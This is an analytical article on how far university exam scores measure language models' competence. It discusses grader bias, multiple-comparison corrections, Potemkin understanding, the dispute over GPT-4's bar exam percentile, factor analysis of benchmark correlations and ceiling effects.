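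Choosing graders from different companies may reduce shared bias. Among five open-weight models, Anand found about twice as much disagreement between model families as within them. Running the same model through two providers added almost no independent information. But only a comparison with careful human marks can reveal an error that all the model graders share, and reliability can rise much more than accuracy. In Anand's analysis of the news summaries, moving from ten questions and one grader to 50 questions and nine graders raised the reliability coefficient from 0.71 to 0.96, while the rank correlation with the experts' consensus rose only from 0.60 to 0.71.

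### What LEXam's error bars leave out

GPT-5 leads Gemini-2.5-Pro on LEXam's open questions by 70.2% to 67.4%, a gap much larger than the standard errors of 0.41 and 0.51 points. Fan and colleagues calculated these errors by repeatedly resampling the marked questions, always using the lowest mark from the same three graders. The standard errors therefore show how much the scores might change with other questions, but not with other graders.

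GPT-5's lead is less certain in the individual graders' marks. GPT-4o put Gemini 4.1 points ahead, while DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-32B put GPT-5 ahead by 2.5 and 1.9 points. Averaged over the three graders, the two models are nearly level at 77.3% and 77.4%. GPT-5's lead comes from the lowest-mark rule. That rule may be a good one, but sampling more questions cannot show whether it is.

The six models in the earlier table give a rough estimate of this kind of error. After subtracting each model's average and each grader's leniency, the remaining differences have a standard deviation of about 3.6 points. Averaging three graders' marks would therefore leave an error of about 3.6/√3, or 2.1 points, roughly five times GPT-5's published standard error. This estimate could be too high, because the six models were examples of different grading patterns, not a random sample of the 35. It also applies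 only to the average mark, not the lowest one.

Anand found that resampling only the questions understated the uncertainty of comparisons by a factor of 1.3 to 2.8. LEXam has far more questions than Anand's sets, so the error from questions is smaller and graders account for a larger share of the total.

Fan and colleagues checked whether the gap between model and human marks depended on language and found no significant effect. However, only 13 of the 50 answers they checked were in English. If the gaps had a standard deviation of two points out of ten, the check could easily have missed a language bias of one point, or 10 points on the percentage scale.

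### Ranking models course by course

In a benchmark with many models and courses, many of the models that appear best at a subject such as tax law or organic chemistry will do so by chance. For example, 35 equally good models form 595 pairs, so testing each pair at the usual 5% level would yield about 30 false differences in a single course.

In LEXam's extended multiple-choice experiment, Fan and colleagues report that DeepSeek-V3's accuracy spikes in juvenile criminal law. That course has 24 questions, so the standard error is about 10 points. The experiment covers seven models and 11 courses, which gives 77 results, and the result most inflated by chance will typically be about 2.4 standard errors too high. A spike of more than 20 points in such a course would therefore not be surprising even if DeepSeek-V3 had no special strength there.

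The simplest correction, called the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of comparisons. When two models are compared in 42 courses, a difference in any one course counts as significant only if chance would produce one at least that large no more than about 0.12% of the time. This raises the multiplier for the margin of error from 1.96 to about 3.24.

Researchers should apply the correction to the difference between the two models on each question, because both models answered the same questions. If these differences have a standard deviation of 33 points and a course has 50 questions, the standard error of the average difference is 4.7 points. To count as better in that course, a model would need a lead of about 9 points if the researchers had planned to look at only that course, but about 15 points if they looked for differences in all 42. With this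 correction, researchers will miss some real differences. Where a few false findings would do little harm, they can instead limit the expected share of false results among those they report.

Neither method accounts for grader bias. For open answers, a model's lead should also remain when different graders mark the answers, or when course staff mark a sample of them.

If models differ in overall ability but not in their strengths from course to course, their overall ranking is the best estimate of their ranking in each course. This probably applies to the four EPFL courses in which GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions. GPT-3.5 led by between 1.2 and 4.0 points, about one standard error at most, so these leads are not good evidence that it was better in any of the four.

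Differences between groups of courses can be much clearer, provided the groups are chosen without regard to the results. GPT-4's average lead over GPT-3.5 was 19 points in the 11 computer science courses with multiple-choice questions and 4 points in the eight online life science courses. If the questions are independent, each average has a standard error of less than 3 points. GPT-4's lead therefore did differ between the two groups, but it is unclear from these results whether the subject or the style of the online questions was responsible.

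## Whether exam marks measure a model's competence in the subject

With enough questions and several good graders, researchers can measure quite precisely how well a model answers a course's exam questions, but competence in the subject is broader. A student who passes a databases exam can usually also repair a badly designed table, explain the problem to a colleague and notice when a query returns nonsense, even if the exam asked for none of these. Lecturers rely on this link between marks and broader competence whenever they give a mark, and their long experience with students supports it. Researchers need separate evidence that the link holds for language models.

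### Why a few questions are enough for students

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) argue in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* that exam marks can indicate a person's competence because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. For example, a haiku has three lines of five, seven and five syllables. Someone who thinks the middle line has eight will get haikus wrong in the same way every time, so one well-chosen question exposes the mistake.

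They put this formally. An interpretation of a concept is a function f that labels every relevant example or statement x as valid (1) or invalid (0). One interpretation, f*, is correct. The interpretations that people actually hold, right and wrong, form a set F. A keystone is a smallest set of questions S for which

if f is in F and f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, then f = f*

Suppose people hold only three views of what a haiku is: a poem with lines of five, seven and five syllables, which is correct, one with lines of five, eight and five, or any three-line poem. Asking whether a poem of five, eight and five syllables is a haiku is then a keystone on its own, because only people with the correct view say no. A language model could also say no, yet accept a poem of five, seven and six syllables. Nobody in the example would give both answers, so the question does not test for that mistake.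 Mancoridis and colleagues use the term Potemkin understanding, after the fake villages, for passing a keystone without understanding the concept.

They accept that a model that scores 95% on a random sample of exam questions should score about 95% on another sample from the same source. But they doubt that its score shows how well it can use the same concepts in other ways.

An exam made for people can be a valid test of a model that misunderstands concepts in ways people don't, provided that few of these misunderstandings go undetected. "Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" is too strict in claiming that such exams are valid only if models misunderstand concepts in the same ways as people. For instance, a model might accept as a haiku any poem whose second line has eight syllables, however many lines follow. The keystone question in the paper's example would detect this misunderstanding,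 even though none of the people in the example has it. Only experiments can show how many misunderstandings an exam misses.

### Hard questions and easy ones

Lecturers usually assume that a student who solves the hard problems can also do the easy ones, so an exam need not test every basic skill. The results from Karlsruhe put this assumption in doubt for models. The lecturers had labelled 51 of the SciEx questions easy, 71 medium and 32 hard. Students did better on the easier questions, and so did several weaker models. Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4V did better on the harder ones, where they also beat the students by the widest margin.

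Dinh and colleagues also compared marks question by question and found a correlation of 0.4 to 0.6 between a model's marks and the student averages. They take this as a sign that different questions are difficult for models and for students. But a single student's marks would not match the class average closely either. Suppose the share of students who get a question right ranges evenly from 0 to 100% across the exam, and marks are all or nothing. A student whose chance of getting each question right equals that share would have a correlation of only √(1/3), or 0.58, with the class average, because one attempt at a question is a noisy measure of that chance. Partial credit would raise this figure and a narrower range of difficulty would lower it. The models may therefore have been almost as typical as many of the students.

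The lecturers' comments are better evidence of a difference between models and students. Models miscounted the words in a text, had trouble comparing numbers and handled simple geometry badly. Even the better models struggled to follow a simple algorithm. Some of the models still wrote good answers about neural network designs, which a student who made these mistakes would be unlikely to do.

At EPFL, GPT-4 mostly did worse on harder questions, as a student would. Borges and colleagues used lecturers' difficulty ratings for 376 bachelor's and 693 master's questions. Two education researchers also classified 207 questions by the kind of thinking required, from remembering a fact to analysing a problem.

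| Questions | Comparison | Drop in GPT-4's score |
|---|---|---|
| Bachelor's | Very easy to very hard | 38 points |
| Bachelor's | Easy to hard | 11.5 points |
| Master's | Medium to hard | 15.75 points |

GPT-4 also did better at remembering than at applying or analysing. On 197 questions with student results, it tended to do well where students did well. But on some questions where students averaged between 50% and 90%, human graders marked GPT-4's answers mostly or entirely incorrect. These questions typically required mathematical derivations and long calculations.

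The models' weakness in mathematics may explain why the two studies disagree. Dinh and colleagues suggest that some easy questions in SciEx were hard for the models because they were mathematical, while some hard questions were easy for them because they asked for long texts. If the hard questions at EPFL involved more derivations than the easy ones, the same weakness would make the models do worse on the hard questions there.

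The mix of exams could also have reversed the pattern in SciEx. Imagine a model that does worse on hard questions in both of two exams:

| Exam | Easy questions | Score | Hard questions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theory | 40 | 50% | 10 | 30% |
| Human–computer interaction | 10 | 80% | 40 | 70% |
| Both together | 50 | 56% | 50 | 62% |

In the combined results, the model seems to do better on hard questions than on easy ones. The gap between subjects can explain this only if it was larger for the models than for the students, who took the same exams and did not do better on the hard questions. Chance may also have contributed. If marks for single questions have a standard deviation of 35 points, the difference between a model's averages on the 51 easy and 32 hard questions has a standard error of about 8 points.

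Both studies found basic tasks that students could do and strong models could not, so a good mark on the difficult part of an exam is weaker evidence that a model knows the basics than it would be for a student. Neither study suggests that hard questions are generally easy for models.

### Explaining a concept and using it

Mancoridis and colleagues tested whether models that can define a concept can also use it. They asked seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as slant rhyme, Pareto optimality and the sunk cost fallacy. When a model defined a concept correctly, they asked it to recognise examples of the concept, produce an example under given constraints, and edit a text so that it became an example or stopped being one.

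In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme. It then completed a poem with a word that did not rhyme, and recognised this when asked.

The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. The researchers report how often the models then failed as a "potemkin rate". For tasks where guessing would be right half the time, the researchers double the share of failures, so a rate of 1 means no better than chance. Doubling makes failures look more frequent than they were, so the last column of this table gives the share before doubling. The last two rows come from further tests in which the models checked their own work.

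| Task | Published rate | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising examples | 0.55 | 28% |
| Producing examples | 0.40 | 40% |
| Editing examples | 0.40 | 40% |
| Agreeing with its own example | 0.22 | 11% |
| Agreeing with its own answer to a related question | 0.62 | 31% |

The models often failed on concepts that they had just defined correctly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed to produce a correct example 23% of the time, and Qwen2-VL 62% of the time.

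One objection is that a definition alone is too little evidence of understanding. Mancoridis and colleagues agree that a student who can state the quadratic formula may not understand it until they have applied it a few times. They therefore simulated a stricter test, in which a model also had to classify several examples correctly before they looked at its answers to ten more. Requiring those correct answers improved performance on the ten only modestly. However, if a model had to get all ten right, this is a demanding measure, because a model that is right 95% of the time would do so in only about 60% of cases.

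Another objection is that people might fail these tasks too. The researchers reply with examples of mistakes that nobody who understood the concept would make. The individual examples are convincing, but the experiment did not measure how often people who can define a concept fail to use it. Some tasks also had debatable answers. The psychology tasks used 40 posts from an internet forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, and experts in behavioural science decided which biases the posts showed. Someone who can define the sunk cost fallacy might still disagree with the experts about a particular post.

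Students also learn definitions without understanding them. The SciEx lecturers mention exams with questions that students can answer by memorizing the lecture content. Many exams therefore ask students to apply a concept as well as define it, so the results for definitions probably exaggerate how misleading such an exam would be.

The experiment also cannot show how much we can infer about a model from a correct definition. That would require comparing models that defined a concept correctly with models that did not, but only about 13 of the 224 definitions (one for each model and concept) were wrong.

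The last test in the table starts with questions closer to those in an exam, taken from the MMLU benchmark. When a model answered one correctly, the researchers had it write five related questions and answer them, sometimes wrongly on purpose. The same model then graded each answer. In one example, Claude correctly wrote that two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers are third cousins, then marked this answer as wrong.

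Mancoridis and colleagues call the resulting rate a lower bound, because every disagreement involves at least one mistake and the method misses wrong answers that the model accepts. This reasoning applies to the 31%, not to the doubled figure of 0.62. A model can also misgrade an answer without misunderstanding the concept.

The two self-checks seem to measure different things. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o disagreed most often with their own examples, but had the lowest and third-lowest rates of disagreement with their own answers. OpenAI's o3-mini almost always agreed with its own examples, but disagreed with a third of its answers. This makes it hard to treat either rate as a measure of a model's general tendency to misunderstand.

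Even so, the models in the experiment often failed at tasks that lecturers would expect of any student who had given the same correct definition. All of the models date from 2025 or earlier, so their failure rates are weak evidence about current models.

### Which students sat the exam

Researchers often interpret a model's mark by comparing it with students' marks. In SciEx, the comparison was uneven because only the students had a time limit and had taken the course. The choice of students also affects the comparison, as a dispute over the American bar exam shows.

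When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it said the model had scored in about the top 10% on the Uniform Bar Exam, which many US states use to license lawyers. GPT-4 scored 298 out of 400, with 158 out of 200 on the multiple-choice questions and 140 out of 200 on the essays. The organisation that writes the exam does not publish percentiles, so the ranking must have come from another source.

Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, found no explanation of the figure in OpenAI's technical report. It roughly matches a chart for the bar exam that Illinois held in February 2019. But most people who take the exam in February are repeating it after failing in July, and they score much lower on average. In February 2021, for example, 426 of the 710 candidates in Illinois were repeaters. Martínez estimated where the same score would fall in other groups:

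| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates | about 90th | 95th | 69th |
| July candidates | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time candidates | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| First-time candidates who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

The last two rows are estimates that assume normally distributed scores. The paper's abstract gives the 48th percentile for the whole exam among those who passed, but the 45th fits the other figures better. About 62% of first-time candidates scored below GPT-4 and 31% failed, so GPT-4 beat (62 − 31)/(100 − 31), or about 45%, of those who passed.

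Daniel Martin Katz and Michael Bommarito, two of the researchers who gave GPT-4 the exam, rejected the criticism. According to Reuters' *Stellar or so-so?* (2023), they called the 90th percentile a conservative estimate because they had left out GPT-4's high essay scores and used results from before the pandemic, which they thought had harmed students' learning. Neither reason addresses the objection that February candidates are an unusually weak group. Katz and Bommarito had mentioned the percentile only in a footnote and planned to correct misunderstandings in the final version of their paper.

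GPT-4's score was also uncertain. Martínez repeated the multiple-choice test and got almost the same result, 75.6% correct against 75.7%, but the essay marks were more doubtful. The graders were lawyers who had not been trained as bar examiners, and they did not use the official mark scheme. They compared GPT-4's essays with published "good answers" from Maryland, whose marks are unknown. The multiple-choice score also depended on the prompt and settings. GPT-4 got 70.9% of the questions right when simply asked to answer them, and 79.5% with worked examples and the best settings. Among candidates who passed, that is the difference between the 48th percentile and the 82nd.

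None of this casts much doubt on GPT-4's pass. The most common pass mark was 270, so GPT-4 would still have passed if the graders had overrated its essays by up to 28 points out of 200. Its pass also did not depend on which candidates took the exam, unlike the claim that it did better than nine out of ten of them.

Even a correct percentile would not show how GPT-4 compares with lawyers at legal work. Martínez points out that the exam does not cover the law of any particular state. He also argues that the closed-book exam was effectively open-book for GPT-4, because it had absorbed so much text in training. That is a good objection to comparing GPT-4 with the candidates, but it matters less for judging competence, since practising lawyers can look things up too.

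### Scores that rise together

Models that score high on one test tend to score high on others. This is the best evidence that exam marks reflect a broader ability, because such a pattern would be surprising if each test measured only skill at answering its own questions.

In the Oxford master's thesis *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) analysed the results of 4,395 language models on 19 tasks, which ranged from logic puzzles to detecting sarcasm. The average correlation between two tasks was 0.64. The correlation was 0.93 between two tasks about recalling details from lists, but only 0.11 between a task about sports and a puzzle about liars. Earlier studies that Kearns summarises found average correlations of 0.56 across 29 models and 0.73 across 591.

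Researchers use factor analysis to look for a small number of abilities behind such correlations. It treats each score as a weighted sum of hidden factors plus an error that belongs to that task alone:

score on task i = Lᵢ₁F₁ + Lᵢ₂F₂ + … + eᵢ

F₁ and F₂ are a model's levels on the factors, and the weights L, called loadings, are the same for every model. With a single factor and standardised scores, the correlation between two tasks is the product of their loadings. If every task had a loading of 0.8, every correlation would be 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.64.

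Psychologists expect tests of the same ability to correlate with each other, and to correlate less with tests of other abilities. If a model's marks in algebra predict its marks in geometry and history equally well, the algebra exam may measure something real, but there is little reason to call it mathematical competence.

The first results seem to fit that worrying case. In one of the earlier studies, a single factor explained 65.6% of the variation in scores. A standard factor model of Kearns's own data also had one dominant factor, which accounted for 72% of the variation the tasks shared. Kearns argues that such factors mostly reflect a model's size, measured by its number of adjustable values. Larger models generally do better at everything, and after Kearns removed the effect of size, the average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48.

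Kearns then proposed a "structured capabilities" model, in which a language model's size influences the factors and scores follow an S-shaped curve, because they cannot go below the level of guessing or above 100%. Three smaller factors replaced the dominant one, accounting for 41%, 36% and 14% of the common variation. This is weaker evidence about size than it seems, because a version with the S-shaped curve but without size gave almost the same three factors, so the curve probably removed the dominant factor.

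Predicting scores gave more useful evidence about competence. Kearns left out one task at a time, estimated the models' abilities from the other 18, and used these estimates to predict the best fifth of the scores on the missing task. The average squared error was 1.16, compared with 3.56 for predictions from model size alone. A rival way of summarising the 18 tasks had an error of 1.47, which is not significantly worse. With either method, scores on some tasks helped predict scores on others beyond what model size alone could predict.

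This supports the idea of shared ability, but predictions for a single subject can still be far off. If two exams have a correlation of 0.64 and the models' scores on the second have a standard deviation of 15 points, a prediction from the first exam will typically be off by about 11.5 points. The correlations also come from models ranging from under one billion to over 140 billion parameters, and would probably be lower among models of similar strength.

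High correlations are also compatible with Potemkin understanding, because they compare models with each other and do not show how well any of them can do a task. In this invented example, the correlation between defining concepts and applying them is exactly 1:

| Model | Defining concepts | Applying concepts |
|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 5% |
| B | 40% | 15% |
| C | 60% | 25% |
| D | 80% | 35% |
| E | 90% | 40% |

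Anyone choosing between the models could safely use the definitions test, but anyone who inferred from E's 90% that it could apply the concepts would be badly wrong. A lecturer could make that inference about a student only because most students who score 90% on the first test do well on the second. Factor analysis also can't show how models would perform on tasks that nobody tested. If all the tests use short questions with known answers, a shared factor may include skill at answering short questions.

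### How well benchmarks support their claims

Kearns also took part in *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a much wider study of whether benchmarks measure what their creators say they measure. In it, 29 experts reviewed 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. They recorded what each benchmark was meant to measure, which tasks it used, how it scored them and what its creators claimed.

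| What the reviewers looked for | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| A definition of what the benchmark measures | 78.2% |
| Evidence that it measures this | 53.4% |
| Material from human exams or other existing sources | 38.2% |
| A comparison with people | 32.4% |
| A comparison with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty | 16.0% |
| Complete real-world tasks | under 10% |

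Almost half of the definitions concerned ideas that experts define differently or cannot define clearly. Two people reviewed each of 46 papers, and their agreement, corrected for chance, averaged 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement. The figures also describe what the benchmarks' creators reported, and a benchmark can be a good measure even if nobody has presented evidence for it.

Bean and colleagues recommend that benchmark creators define precisely what they want to measure, including what they leave out, and measure each part separately. For a course in operating systems, this could mean separate scores for explaining a concept, finding a fault in a program and designing a solution. A single course score would not show whether a model could only explain concepts.

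They also recommend testing for skills that affect the score but are not part of the subject. If a model must answer in a particular format, researchers can test whether it can use the format at all, or let it try again after a formatting mistake.

Another recommendation is to choose questions that represent the whole subject. Exams often don't do this, for reasons that make sense when testing students. Bean and colleagues give the example of a mathematics competition without calculators, where the organisers choose numbers that are easy to work with. A model's score would not predict how well it handles larger numbers. Exams also rarely ask the same question in several wordings, because that would waste students' time. Doing so is useful when testing models, since small changes in wording can change their answers.

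They prefer new questions to reused ones, partly because old questions may have been in the training data. But experienced lecturers have refined university exams, and student results are available for comparison. Replacing the exams could lose these advantages, so researchers could instead keep them and add new questions that use the same concepts in other ways.

### What exams measure when scores are near the top

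A committee at MIT (2026) wrote that AI can produce credible solutions and reasonable responses to "almost any written assignment in our undergraduate curriculum", including essays, proofs, programs, and problems in mathematics and science. The committee had members from every school of the university and spent five months on research and meetings. In *AI and education*, MIT's president, Kornbluth (2026), released the report on 25 August and called the arrival of generative AI a watershed for higher education.

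The claim covers written work, not laboratory courses or supervised exams, and a credible solution is not always correct. It still describes much stronger performance than in 2023, when GPT-4 failed some EPFL courses at a pass mark of 50%. By 2025, GPT-5 had reached 70% on LEXam's open questions, and ChatGPT performed as well as first-year mathematics students at a British university.

As models get better, exams become worse at telling them apart. This is called a ceiling effect. In a common model of test results, the chance of a right answer depends on the gap between a test-taker's ability θ and the difficulty β of the question:

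P(right answer) = 1 / (1 + e^(β − θ))

Two models with abilities of 4 and 5 would score 98.2% and 99.3% on questions with a difficulty of 0, but 38% and 62% on questions with a difficulty of 4.5. If the two models' results are independent, a typical gap becomes statistically significant after about 730 of the easy questions or about 30 of the hard ones.

Mistakes in the exam also matter more when scores are close to the maximum, because most of the remaining answers marked wrong may come from impossible questions, like those in the MIT curriculum dataset, or from a grader that rejects valid but unusual proofs. Before researchers interpret the last few points, they need to read the answers that lost marks and check whether the mistake was in the answer, the question or the grading.

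An exam on which models score close to 100% is still useful as a check on the basics. If a new version of a model drops from 98% to 85%, it has a problem, and the questions it missed may show what the problem is. The exam can also test whether a cheaper model is good enough for the same questions. It is less useful for ruling out rare mistakes, because by the Wilson interval a perfect score on 100 questions is compatible with a true score as low as 96%, or one wrong answer in 27. That error rate could matter a great deal to an engineer who relies on the answers, though it hardly matters to a student who wants to pass.

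### Passing needs less evidence than competence

To show that a student could pass a course with a model's answers, researchers need the marks that the course would give those answers and a total above the pass mark. They do not need to show that the model understood the questions or would do well on other tasks, because the course does not test that.

The pass mark can also be well below what people would call mastery. GPT-3.5 got only a third of the points in SciEx, but this gave it an average grade of 3.9, just good enough to pass. Its passing average is therefore weak evidence that it was competent in computer science.

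A higher exam mark supports a claim of competence but is not enough to establish it. Researchers also need evidence that models which do well on the exam do well on the related tasks that people care about. They could ask a model to define a concept, apply it to an unfamiliar case and find the mistake in someone else's solution, then give the same tasks to students with a similar exam mark. If the model's results dropped much more from one task to the next than the students' did, the exam mark would be weaker evidence of competence for the model than for the students. Otherwise, it would be unfair to demand more proof of understanding from a model than from a student.

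Lecturers now have a similar problem with students, since a good take-home assignment may be the work of a model. The committee at MIT recommends oral exams, portfolios of the whole semester's work, and assignments that students discuss in class. It warns against simply giving more weight to timed exams, which leave little room for careful thought. Follow-up questions help lecturers find out whether students understand the work they handed in. They can also show when a model gives a correct definition but misapplies it. Researchers have to ask models a wider range of follow-up questions, because models may not make the mistakes that lecturers have learned to expect from students.
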